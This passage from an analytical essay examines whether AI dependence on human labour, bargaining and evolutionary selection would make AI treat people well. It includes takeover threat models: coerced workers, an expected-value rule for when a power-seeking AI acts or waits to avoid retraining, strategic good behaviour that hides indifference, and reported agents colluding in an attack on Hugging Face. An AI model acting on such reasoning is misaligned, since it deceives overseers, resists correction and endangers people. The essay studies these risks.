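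Companies have already begun to record workers' skills in simpler jobs. Asimov, a San Francisco startup, pays people to wear sensors while they work. Trial and error looks less promising in a chip factory, where a wafer can spend months in production and some mistakes show up only at the end. Cotra's forecast is therefore more plausible if AI learns from the experts while they are still at work than if it has to learn from scratch without them.

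The last 1 per cent of tasks may be harder to automate than the rest. According to Lee, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 per cent would take. Factories can avoid the problem by bolting a simple robot to the floor and hiring someone to bring it parts. That person costs little compared with the value of what the robot produces, so the company gains little by automating her job. You can't tell how many such people a factory needs from success rates alone, because a robot that drops a nut can pick up another without help, while one that jams the line needs someone to come.

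Companies therefore have a strong profit motive to automate, but it may not lead them to automate everything. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, argued that chip factories are a special case, because demand for AI chips is enormous and trained staff are scarce. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but doubted that automating routine tasks would speed things up much. She added that there may be less incentive to automate suppliers further up the chain. Cotra's answer is that general-purpose robots could do the work. Language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text, and she expects robots to learn physical skills in a similar way.

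Much of the forty-year gap between Lee's and Cotra's forecasts comes from this point. If each task needs its own robot and engineers, the date depends on whichever of many thousands of tasks takes longest to automate. If one kind of robot can learn nearly all of them, they could be automated in quick succession. Most of the evidence from 2026 favours Lee. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, the robotics company Galbot had to retrain its robot for every new item it had to pick up. In January Holson set a second list of challenges, which included making a bed and hammering a nail, and more than seven months later Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of them. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which nobody designed to control robots, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. Cotra's forecast depends on AI transferring its abilities to physical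 tasks in this way much more often.

AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory research until it produced tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Lee thinks this technology might take decades to develop. He compares it to flight, where engineers have built aircraft that outdo birds in some respects but are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch. Production figures and test scores are little help in judging this possibility. The possibility is a reason to distrust very low probabilities, but it doesn't support any particular date.

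Many people who work on robots are closer to Lee. The roboticist Rodney Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match human workers at lower cost within decades. But Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics company Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself, though founders have reasons to be optimistic. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives an older estimate of more than a century. Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that AI would need and had language models rate the difficulty of each, so the estimate is weak evidence.

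Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments more than tripled in a year, so by that test the evidence from 2026 counts slightly against him. But Denain and Rivière warn that the numbers are still tiny and that most buyers want robots for research or marketing. Ten years looks optimistic for AI to keep its machines running without people, because robots would have to learn so many physical skills soon, and every essential supplier would then have to adopt them. But a chance of less than 10 per cent within twenty years seems too low, given that one robot's failures fell by almost four-fifths in four months.

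### From millions of people to thousands

People could lose their leverage over AI long before the number of workers it needs falls to zero. A few thousand workers would be much easier to bribe, threaten or deceive all at once than tens of millions in many countries. Cotra worries that once so few workers are needed, an AI system trying to take power could get by with a small group of coerced people or willing defectors.

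Suppose one person in 10,000 would willingly help such a system (another invented figure). In a world of 8 billion, that is 800,000 people, far too few to run today's chain but more than enough for one that needs 5,000. They might need little training, because the AI could watch through cameras on their heads and instruct them through earpieces. Lee thinks this kind of arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything cheaply. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because the remaining tasks are scattered all over the world, and he hopes people would refuse.

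Most people would then have leverage only through the few workers the AI still needed. A small group can still be powerful. If only 300 engineers could repair the world's lithography machines, a strike by all of them would soon seriously disrupt chipmaking. The danger is greatest when the AI needs few people and can easily replace those who refuse to work.

### Using what people have built

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, guess that an AI system that wanted independence could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it developed something better. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that it could run on existing computers, use existing robots to build better robot factories, and develop its own biotechnology in existing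 DNA laboratories until it was completely self-sufficient. Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans started out naked on the savannah and still built a technological civilisation.

That took people a very long time, so the comparison shows that it is possible but not that it would be quick. Human infrastructure also includes the people who run it. An AI that took over a power station would still need the crew to come to work, whether it paid them, threatened them or hid the takeover from them. Yudkowsky and Soares's guess is therefore compatible with AI depending on people for a long time. Whether that dependence would restrain the AI is a separate question.

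James Lovelock, the English scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep the Earth habitable, expected machines to need life for much longer. In *Novacene* (2019), he argued that superintelligent machines would need a cool planet as we do, because an overheated Earth would be as deadly to electronic life as to ours. The sun is slowly getting brighter, and plants and plankton help offset the warming by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Lovelock therefore thought the machines would want to keep the living world going.

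This has some basis in physics, because data centres have to release their heat into air or water, and that gets harder as both get warmer. But the sun brightens by only about 1 per cent every 100 million years, so machines would have plenty of time to build a sunshade in orbit or move elsewhere. Heat from their own industry could become a problem much sooner, and Cotra lists it among the things a self-sufficient AI civilisation would probably have to deal with.

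Even if Lovelock was right, the machines he described would need living things, not people in particular. Plankton and forests took carbon dioxide out of the air for hundreds of millions of years before people existed.

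## Does needing people give an AI a reason to treat them well?

If an AI system killed everyone tonight, nobody would be left to run the power stations, and the system would soon stop working. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, raises this point against a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which people lose a conflict with a powerful AI and all fall dead in the same second. Even if the AI had electricity, its graphics chips would last only about five to seven years, and it would have killed everyone who knew how to make more.

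The AI could try to learn those jobs before it acted. AI Impacts replies that the AI couldn't rely on its skills until it had tested them, and that people would find it far easier to notice an AI running its own chip factory than one lying about its goals. But companies want AI to run chip factories, so an AI preparing to do without people could look exactly like one doing its job well.

An AI could also force or persuade the workers to serve it. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the AI would need the cooperation of skilled people all over the world, but it would get easier as the AI needed fewer of them.

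One reader replied that the argument shows only that a hostile AI would need people for "more than zero days". That's a bit harsh, since the period could last decades, but the argument does say nothing about what happens afterwards. An AI that wants power in the long run would compare acting now with waiting. Let $q_0$ be its chance of surviving without people if it acts now, $q_1$ its chance if it waits until robots can do the work, and $r$ the chance that people retrain it or shut it down in the meantime. It does better to wait if

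$(1 - r)\,q_1 > q_0$

Suppose $q_0$ is 0.05, $q_1$ is 0.9 and $r$ is 0.3 (all invented). Waiting gives the AI a 63 per cent chance of success, against 5 per cent for acting now, so it waits. But if people are almost certain to retrain it, with $r$ at 0.95, waiting gives it only a 4.5 per cent chance. Acting now is then slightly better, even though the AI will probably destroy itself. Needing people therefore does little to deter an AI that expects them to retrain it.

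The argument also assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. AI Impacts acknowledges this, and points out that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power. Such an AI could still do a lot of damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and some were willing to fail their own tasks to help the others, so concern for their own survival would hardly have stopped them.

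### What an AI can afford and what it wants

An AI that needs people's labour has a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but it could do that without treating them well. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers for their wealth, which gave them a reason to feed those workers but also to hunt down anyone who escaped. An AI that depended on electricians might similarly stop them from leaving.

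An AI might treat people well for as long as it needed them, while it built machines to replace them. Needing them would restrict what it did but wouldn't change what it wanted. A lodger who can't stand his landlady may pay the rent on time and do the washing-up because he has nowhere else to live, and she will find out what he really thinks of her when he gets his own flat. Good behaviour from an AI that needs people is therefore weak evidence of alignment, since an AI that didn't care about them would also have good reason to behave well.

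Dependence might still improve an AI's values indirectly. While people control the machines it runs on, they can keep testing and retraining it. And if an AI earns rewards by cooperating for many years, training might make cooperation a habit that continues after the AI no longer needs to cooperate. But training could equally teach the AI to cooperate only when doing so benefits it, and it would be hard to tell which lesson the AI had learned until cooperation stopped benefiting it.

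### What an uncaring AI would pay

Mohseni (2026) asks in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* when an AI that cared nothing for people would still leave them better off than they were before AI. In his model, people and the AI divide a stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. The AI can't use anything that people get, but if people get too little to keep working, it loses their labour and produces less. It therefore gives people resources only to keep them working, and no more than their labour is worth to it.

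Let $x$ be people's share of the resources. The AI's capability $\kappa$ is how much it could produce towards its own goal if it had all the resources and people's help. Its independence $\theta$ is the fraction of this output that it could still produce without people's help, so 0 means full dependence and 1 means none. People stay productive if their share is at least $\bar{x}$.

Without people, the AI produces $\kappa\theta$. With them, it produces $\kappa(1-x)$, as long as $x$ is at least $\bar{x}$. It gains from working with people only if the second amount is larger, which means that

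$x < 1 - \theta$

Mohseni measures how well off people are with the formula

$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx}$

where $s$ is how productive resources are in people's hands. Each extra unit of resources helps them less than the one before, and their welfare never passes 1. Before AI, they had all the resources and $s$ was 1, so the pre-AI baseline is $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. AI raises $s$, for example by developing better crops and medicines, so people can live equally well on a smaller share. The share they need is $x_h = 1/s$. If $s$ is 5, they need 0.2 of the resources.

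An uncaring AI can therefore gain from a deal that also leaves people above the baseline only if

$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h)$

Suppose $\kappa$ is 100, $s$ is 5 and people need 5 per cent of the resources to keep working. If the AI's independence is 0.5, it produces 50 alone. It could leave people 30 per cent of the resources and produce 70, and both sides would be better off. If its independence is 0.9, it produces 90 alone and won't give people more than 10 per cent. At that share their welfare is about 0.39, far below the baseline. The threshold is an independence of 0.8, where the most the AI would give people is the 20 per cent they need to reach the baseline.

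This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI ten times as capable would produce ten times as much with people's help and ten times as much without it, so their help would add the same share of its output. The imaginary chip factory described earlier had an independence of 0.6 when it reached parity, because it could make 9,000 wafers a month without people and 15,000 with them. If the whole economy were like that factory, an uncaring AI could still find it worthwhile to keep people above the baseline, even though losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people.

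If AI made resources in people's hands 20 times as productive, people would need only 5 per cent of them, and a mutually beneficial exchange would be possible up to an AI independence of 0.95, where 1 means the AI doesn't need people at all. At full independence, no such exchange is possible, because everything people receive is a loss to the AI. There is a precedent in biology. Most complex cells depend on mitochondria, small structures inside them that help release energy from food. Mohseni notes that a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to meet the need its mitochondrion had met, and then lost the mitochondrion.

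People would have another kind of leverage if they could damage the AI. If they could destroy 30 of the 100 units that a fully independent AI produces, it would rather give them the 20 per cent they need than fight. This isn't a mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist. The threat also weakens as the AI grows. If its output rises to 1,000 and people can still destroy only 30, it won't give up more than 3 per cent of the resources to avoid a fight.

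The model is deliberately crude. It treats the AI's loss as all or nothing, although an economy that lost a few workers would produce only a little less. Mohseni also assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. He shows what would follow if this happened but doesn't show that it will, and forecasts of when it might happen differ by decades.

### Why being needed doesn't guarantee a good deal

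Even an AI that needs people might leave them worse off than before. Negotiators compare an offer with what they would get if the talks failed, which may be much worse than what they had before they met the other side. A small farmer who has sold her equipment and agreed to supply only one supermarket may accept a price she would have refused ten years earlier. People could be in the same position if AI has taken over their land, energy and institutions by the time they have to negotiate.

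Mohseni predicts the agreed share with a standard formula from bargaining theory. The two sides choose the $x$ that maximises

$(u_H - d_H)^{1-p}\,(u_A - d_A)^{p}$

where $u_H$ and $u_A$ are what people and the AI get from the deal, and $d_H$ and $d_A$ are what they get if talks fail. The AI's bargaining power $p$ runs from 0 to 1 and covers advantages such as being more patient or acting faster. The table gives the results for an AI that depends on people completely ($\theta = 0$), again with $s = 5$, if people would lose half of their pre-AI welfare when talks fail.

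| AI's bargaining power | People's share | People's welfare (baseline 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.84 |
| 0.85 | 18% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.32 |

In every row, the AI would produce nothing without people. Yet when it has all the bargaining power, it offers them only as much as they would have if they refused. If that is less than they need to keep working, it offers them just enough to keep working.

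Mohseni tried over 16,000 combinations of values for the model's quantities. In 62 per cent of them, people and an uncaring AI could have made a deal that helped both, but they reached one in only 37 per cent. The gap came from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely each outcome is.

In the model, people can raise their share by playing several AI systems off against each other, but never above $1-\theta$. Similarly, two companies that both need a driver may bid up her wages, but neither will pay her more than her driving is worth.

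### How much would an independent AI have to care?

Once an AI no longer needs people and no longer has anything to fear from them, it has to care about them if they are to stay above the baseline. In the model, its alignment $\alpha$ is the weight it gives to people's welfare, and $1-\alpha$ is the weight it gives to its own goal. A fully independent AI with all the bargaining power leaves people above the baseline only if $\alpha$ is greater than

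$\alpha^* = \dfrac{\kappa}{\kappa + u_H'(x_h)}$

Here $u_H'(x_h)$ is the rate at which people's welfare rises with resources when they are exactly at the baseline. It equals $s/e$, or about 1.84 when $s = 5$. Mohseni also gives a minimum that applies however well people bargain.

| AI's capability | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power | Minimum for any bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
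| 2 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal for every hectare it leaves to people, so it must care about them more to leave them that land. At a capability of 2, it must value a unit of human welfare slightly more than a unit of its own goal, and at 200, about 109 times as much. The exact numbers mean little because they depend on the units used to measure each side's welfare, but for any fixed choice of units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows.

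That conclusion depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from extra resources keeps growing relative to the value people get from them. If AI makes people's resources more productive at the same rate, the required alignment stops rising. Starting with a capability of 2 and $s = 5$, it would stay at 0.52. If $s$ always equalled capability, it would stay at about 0.73. In Mohseni's original calculations, about 42 per cent of the combinations needed an alignment of 0.9 or more, but none did when he repeated the calculations with a goal whose value didn't grow with capability.

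The premise is plausible for an AI that wants to make as many copies of itself as possible, and much less plausible for one that wants to keep a single city's water clean. But we don't know which kind of goal future training will produce, and an AI with a modest goal might still want spare resources in case something went wrong. This is a good reason to want AI systems whose goals are easy to satisfy, but weaker evidence that people need a nearly perfectly aligned AI.

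### Would comparative advantage keep people employed?

Economists have an old reason to think that people could still earn a living when machines are better at everything. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but employs him anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, meaning he gives up less by doing it than the investor does.

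In an example from Noahpinion's 2026 repost of the essay, a given amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value an hour doing a doctor's work or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. To complete the example, we can assume she would produce only $50 an hour as an engineer.

| One hour of work by | As a doctor | As an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $1,000 | $2,000 |
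| A person | $200 | $50 |

If the AI sees patients and the person does the engineering, they produce $1,050 between them. If they swap jobs, they produce $2,200. The AI is five times as good a doctor as the person, but it gives up $2 of engineering for every dollar of doctoring, while she gives up only 25 cents. So it makes sense for her to see the patients.

The argument requires computing power to be limited, since with unlimited computing the AI could do both jobs. Smith thinks the argument would still hold if computing got cheaper, because a richer society would find new uses for AI, so there would always be something better for it to do than the least valuable jobs.

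In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) explains why people couldn't count on being the only doctors. If computing kept growing and AI did only engineering, the economy would have more and more engineering but no more medical care. Extra care would become so valuable that AI would start seeing patients too. Human doctors could still work alongside it, but nobody would pay them more than it cost to replace them with computing. If replacing a doctor for an hour uses computing that could earn $300 elsewhere, her hourly wage can't go above $300.

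This limit could still be high. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than they were before AI could do all human work, even though labour's share of total income falls towards zero. But he assumes that computing resources, which include the energy used for physical work, can grow without limit.

The outlook is worse if people and AI compete for land and energy. To use invented figures, suppose the doctor earns $1,600 a day and her food, housing and power cost $100, but the owners of a data centre could make $5,000 a day with the land and power that supply her needs. They bid up the price, and soon she can't afford to eat. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, and her patients are still better off for seeing her, but neither fact guarantees that she'll earn enough to live on.

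Smith recognises this exception and illustrates it with horses. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the city land and human labour they needed had become more valuable for other uses. In the repost, he proposes laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. He also thinks chips may be so hard to make that energy never becomes the main limit on AI. That view is reasonable for the next few years, but less so if AI learns to build chip factories cheaply.

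In Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett makes the case for worrying about land. A human workforce can't live for long on wages too low to buy food. But if AI can do every job, wages can fall to whatever it costs to run the AI, which may be less than it costs to feed a person. Barnett describes output with a common economic formula:

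$Y = A L^a K^b W^c$, with $a + b + c = 1$

Here $L$ is the combined labour of people and AI, $K$ is machinery, $W$ is land and $A$ is the level of technology. If labour and machinery both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, wages change by a factor of $1000^{-c}$. They fall by half if $c$ is 0.1, and to about an eighth if it is 0.3. The size of the fall therefore depends heavily on how much production needs land, and better technology could offset it for a long time. Barnett guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

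In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means that people still add something to what the AI produces, so the AI's independence is below 1. If people add 3 per cent to its output but need 20 per cent of the resources to stay above the baseline, an AI that doesn't care about them won't keep them there.

People may not need wages, though. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also have other income, such as from investments. But investment income depends on property rights, which an AI that needs nobody's labour would respect only if it cared about people or if somebody could make it. Smith's argument likewise assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that this could change.

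### Would an AI that doesn't need people leave them alone?

Barnett has also argued that becoming less important might make people safer. In the discussion of his essay on legal rights for AI, *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he wrote that as AI takes over the economy, it will become easier for AI systems to harm people but "less important to do so". He compares people in that future to today's hunter-gatherers. You might have a reason to fight hunter-gatherers if they ran the world's major governments, but they don't, so they almost never get in your way.

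This is a good answer to the idea that a powerful AI would attack people because it feared them. But as people become less important, an AI also loses its reasons not to harm them. The scores below are invented to illustrate what an uncaring AI might gain or lose by getting rid of people.

| Effect on the AI | While it needs people | Once it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a threat | +20 | +1 |
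| Frees land and energy | +10 | +10 |
| Loses their labour | −100 | 0 |
| Suffers retaliation | −50 | −1 |
| Total | −120 | +10 |

Barnett is right that the benefit of removing a threat nearly disappears, but people's labour and ability to retaliate, which had protected them, disappear too. The land and energy people use would still be a reason to remove them. Barnett himself considers a version of this problem, noting that people clear forests without any grudge against the animals that live there, but he doubts that AI would treat people the same way.

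Mohseni accepts that Barnett's argument holds for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything people have. People would then keep what they had before AI, although the relationship would no longer be a mutualism. The argument fails if the AI wants the same resources as people, even if it never uses force, because it could outbid them, as the data centre outbid the doctor.

Keeping people alive might take so few resources that even an AI that cared about them only slightly would do it. If Anyone Builds It's *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* estimates that people need about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for 8 billion people, which is tiny for an AI that could capture most of the sun's light. But it points out that needing little energy isn't a reason to do something. Most people could easily afford enough sugar to feed the nearest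 anthill, and never do. The 800 gigawatts also covers only the energy human bodies use, and growing their food takes a great deal of land and sunlight. Still, an AI with a whole solar system might need to care only a little about people to leave them the Earth. The danger is greatest early on, when the AI has only the Earth's resources.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that even a peaceful settlement might be terrible for people. An AI could threaten to release a deadly virus unless people paid it, and both sides would prefer payment to an outbreak. It could then ask for more. As people had less to offer and less ability to fight back, each deal would be worse than the last, until the AI offered them nothing better than a painless death. Barnett answered that the economy would grow so much that people would probably still be better off than if AI had never existed,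 and might enjoy a comfortable retirement. He acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this.

Economic growth helps people if they can keep a share of it. One per cent of an economy a thousand times larger would make them ten times as rich as they are now. But growth doesn't give an AI that owes them nothing a reason to let them keep that 1 per cent.

People may also want more than comfort. If an AI starts to poison a river, they will want to be able to stop it. Suppose that they value control over the AI so highly that no amount of wealth could make up for losing all of it. In Mohseni's model, an AI with all the bargaining power then leaves them above the baseline only if

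$\alpha \ge \dfrac{\rho\,g}{\rho\,g + c}$

where $c$ is how much weight people give to control, $\rho$ is the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI, and $g$ is how much its own goal is worth to it, between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 0.3 and $g$ is 1, the required alignment is 0.25 when $\rho$ is 0.1, and 0.7 when $\rho$ is 0.7. So even an AI with a modest goal, which could easily afford to keep people rich, has to care about them to accept being corrected. The better their oversight works, the more it has to care.

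### Whose labour does the AI need?

In the model so far, humanity negotiates as a single party. In practice, an AI would depend on particular people, and they would have leverage only if the AI couldn't get the same things from anyone else.

Suppose two towns can each repair an AI's chips, and the AI would pay up to 100 for the work. Before AI, each town's standard of living was worth 60. Without the repair contract, it is now worth 40, because the AI has bought up the surrounding farmland. If one town asks for 90, the other can ask for 85, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 40. Both towns are then worse off than before AI, even though the AI can't run without one of them. Mohseni proves that this happens no matter how much the AI needs the repairs, as long as identical groups compete to provide them.

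The towns could do much better by negotiating together, as Emerson suggested weaker parties do. A group that controls a chokepoint, something essential that nobody else can supply, doesn't need a partner. But it may not share what it gains. In one of Mohseni's examples, a twentieth of the population controls everything the AI depends on. Even if the AI is entirely uncaring, this elite stays above the baseline until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92. At an independence of 0.5, everyone else stays above the baseline only if the AI's alignment is at least 0.81.

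Much of this difference comes from assuming that everyone else bargains less effectively than the elite and would lose more if talks failed. When Mohseni gave everyone else the elite's bargaining power and potential losses, they needed no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The example therefore shows that people can be well off on average while most of them are worse off than before, but not that an elite always leaves everyone else behind.

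This matters for proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. A government that can switch off the world's largest data centres has leverage over the AI systems running in them, which it could use to secure cheap medicine for the whole world or a better deal for itself.

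## Would competition among AI systems favour those that help people?

Anyone who bargained with "the AI" would be dealing with many systems, and the mix changes all the time. Companies copy and alter some models, raise money for their successors, and retire the rest. When a chatbot attracts many customers, its maker runs more copies and trains the next version in much the same way. Makers switch off chatbots that customers ignore, and the habits of those chatbots may disappear too.

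This is enough for a form of natural selection. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, some kinds leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. None of these conditions requires a wish to survive. Dandelions spread without wanting to, and a chatbot that flatters its users could spread because those users keep coming back, even if it did nothing to protect itself.

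Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition could make the most influential AI systems selfish, and that systems altruistic towards people would tend to lose out. "Selfish" here describes a system's effects, not its motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the word for any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense, and gives the example of AI managers that lay off thousands of workers. If Hendrycks is right, this undermines Butler's hope that machines will be kind because they need us, since kind machines would tend to die out.

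### Help that benefits rivals too

Suppose two families of AI systems (lines of models that share weights or training methods) both depend on people for repairs. One uses 5 per cent of its resources for public health, and the other uses none. As a result, people live longer and can repair more machines, but they repair machines from both families, so the second family benefits without contributing.

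This is the free-rider problem, and it gets worse with time. If the generous family grows 5 per cent less than its rival in every training cycle, then after 50 cycles its size relative to the rival has fallen to

$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$

of what it was. Families that started out equal now differ in size by a factor of 13. Both needed people just as much throughout, so needing people does nothing by itself to favour the systems that help them. A helpful family has to get some advantage that its rivals don't share.

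### Helping as insurance

Lo and Zhao found that AI systems that help people may have an advantage when things break. Their model divides time into cycles of training and deployment, each lasting three months to a year. In each cycle, every copy of an AI system chooses either to provide a service to people, giving up a fraction $c$ of the resources it could have used to make more copies, or to keep everything for itself. The trait a family passes on is the share of its copies that help.

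In each cycle, the weights or infrastructure a family shares will fail with probability $p$, which affects every copy at once. Copies that nobody restores disappear. People restore a helpful copy with probability $s$, the targeting accuracy, and an unhelpful one with probability $1-s$. If $s$ is 1, they restore every helpful copy and no others. If $s$ is 0.5, helping doesn't change a copy's chance of being restored.

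A family that never helps will therefore outgrow the others until the first shared failure. The table follows four families through 50 cycles, one of which includes such a failure. It assumes that people target perfectly and that helping carries a 5 per cent penalty. A family would reach a size of 100 if there were no penalty and people restored every copy.

| Share of copies that help | Size after 49 normal cycles | Size after the shared failure as well |
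|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 78 | 8 |
| 40% | 37 | 15 |
| 100% | 8 | 8 |

Helping works like insurance, and a family can buy too much of it as well as too little. If people provide only repairs, with no ordinary rewards between failures, selection favours the helpful share

$f^* = \dfrac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\dfrac{1-s}{r} - (1-p)\,\dfrac{h_A/h_H}{r}$

or the nearest possible share if the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1. Here $r = 2s-1$ is the gap between a helpful copy's chance of repair and an unhelpful one's. The family's capacity to repair itself is $h_A$, and people's capacity to repair it is $h_H$.

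Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge, $p/c$, is the value of helping as insurance, which is high when failures are common and helping takes little. Leakage is the repair that people give to unhelpful copies by mistake. Substitution is the protection a family gets from its own repair equipment, which makes people's goodwill less valuable. The next table covers the case where $p$ is 0.02, or one failure in every 50 cycles on average, and $c$ is 0.05.

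| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair, relative to human repair | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Favoured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0 | 28% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 3% |

Even with no self-repair, the favoured share is zero if people judge fewer than about 78 per cent of systems correctly. At 75 per cent accuracy, families that never helped would still do better than those that did.

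These figures assume that each copy chooses independently, so one family can contain both helpful and unhelpful copies. But copies of a model often act alike, as the OpenAI agents did when they joined the attack on Hugging Face. Lo and Zhao also work out the opposite extreme, in which all of a family's copies do the same thing in any one cycle. With the same numbers and no self-repair, their formula shows competition favouring no help at 90 per cent accuracy and constant help above about 92.5 per cent, so a slight improvement in how well people judge AI systems could switch the result from one to the other.

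It is also unclear how often a failure would threaten a whole family. A company can keep spare copies of an AI system's weights and restart it after a crash without judging whether it is worth keeping. A coordinated shutdown fits Lo and Zhao's model better, because somebody would have to decide which systems to bring back. They acknowledge that there is no record of such failures to use in estimating $p$.

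Ordinary payments could matter more than repairs. Suppose people also give bonuses in normal cycles, again with 90 per cent accuracy, so that a helpful copy gets the bonus 90 per cent of the time and an unhelpful one 10 per cent. A bonus worth 6.25 per cent of a copy's normal earnings is then enough to cover the cost of helping, and selection favours help from every copy.

Customers already pay for AI that they find useful or enjoyable, but it may not be good for people in general. If users love a chatbot that makes them lonelier, their money rewards a harmful family of AI systems. The model excludes this case because it assumes that people never favour harmful systems over helpful ones.

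### How the advantage can disappear

Even if people favour helpful systems at first, AI families may find a more efficient way to protect their copies. In the example, helping people takes 5 per cent of a copy's resources and raises its chance of repair from 10 to 90 per cent, or 16 percentage points for each 1 per cent of resources. If putting the same resources into repair robots raised that chance by more, selection would favour families that built robots and gave people no help. In the model, a family gains nothing by combining the two, so selection would switch abruptly from favouring help to favouring robots, though the actual mix of AI systems would change more slowly.

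AI systems could also become too numerous for the people who repair them. In the last row of the table, a family's self-repair is a fifth of what people can do for it, and the favoured share is 3 per cent. If the AI population grows by about 13 per cent while the number of technicians stays the same, that share falls to zero, even though the robots are no better and people judge as well as before. This applies to repairs by hand but not to software, because a single patch can fix any number of copies.

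Like AI families, people face a free-rider problem. They might also stop making the effort to find out which AI systems do good, because everyone benefits from that work, including those who don't do it. A shopper who wants a home assistant can spend an evening reading safety reports or just buy the cheapest one, and her choice will hardly affect how AI companies behave.

In Lo and Zhao's model, if everyone shares the benefits equally, people who make the effort to target carefully have fewer descendants than those who don't, so careful targeting dies out. If careful people keep part of the benefit for themselves, targeting can survive, but only when enough others do it too. In the example without self-repair, if careful people judge perfectly and the rest choose at random, selection favours giving no help unless more than 55 per cent of people are careful. If careful people are right only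 90 per cent of the time, that threshold rises to 69 per cent.

The part about descendants is hard to take literally, since skipping a safety report doesn't lead people to have more children. But people also copy habits that save time, and a firm that spends nothing on checking its AI suppliers can undercut one that does, so the effort could fade much faster than it does in the model. Governments can get round the problem by collecting taxes and paying inspectors, as they do for food safety. Lo and Zhao accept that such institutions could change the result.

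### When some help is too little

Selection may favour some help but not enough for people to survive. In the model, helpful copies make the human population grow faster and unhelpful ones slow its growth or make it shrink. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If they can get stronger without limit, people need the helpful share to be above

$f_{\text{req}} = \dfrac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$

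where $\beta_+$ measures the good that helpful activity does and $\beta_-$ the harm from the rest. Suppose unhelpful activity does half as much harm as helpful activity does good. Then at least a third of the copies have to help, and the 3 per cent in the table is nowhere near enough. If the AI population could also outgrow people without their repairs, people would eventually die out while some AI systems were still helping them.

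Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values for the model's quantities, all with no self-repair. The favoured share was high enough in only 2.4 per cent of them, rising to 36.4 per cent when they added a bonus for normal cycles equal to 20 per cent of a copy's earnings. The ranges they drew from are illustrative, so neither number is a probability of survival, but the comparison suggests that people would do better to reward good systems all the time than to wait until they need rescuing.

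If AI can't repair itself at all, however, people in the model avoid extinction even when AI systems help them too little. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer AI systems, so each failure does more damage. AI then becomes scarcer and less harmful, and the human population recovers. In one simulation, the favoured share was 20 per cent, well below the 32 per cent people needed, yet the human population recovered after the AI population collapsed.

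This safety is bleak, because people get relief only after their numbers have fallen far enough to weaken AI. The result also assumes a limit to how much harm AI can do. The model leaves out sudden disasters, such as an AI that depends totally on people killing everyone in a day and breaking down a week later.

If AI systems can do some of their own repairs, chance can determine whether the helpful share reaches the safe level. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, and the share reached that level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them. They show one run that succeeded and one that didn't. During the first human generation, AI suffered five shared failures in the successful run and only one in the other. The early failures slowed AI's growth and gave people time to increase their capacity for repairs, which made helping people more worthwhile.

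### Penalties that favour appearances

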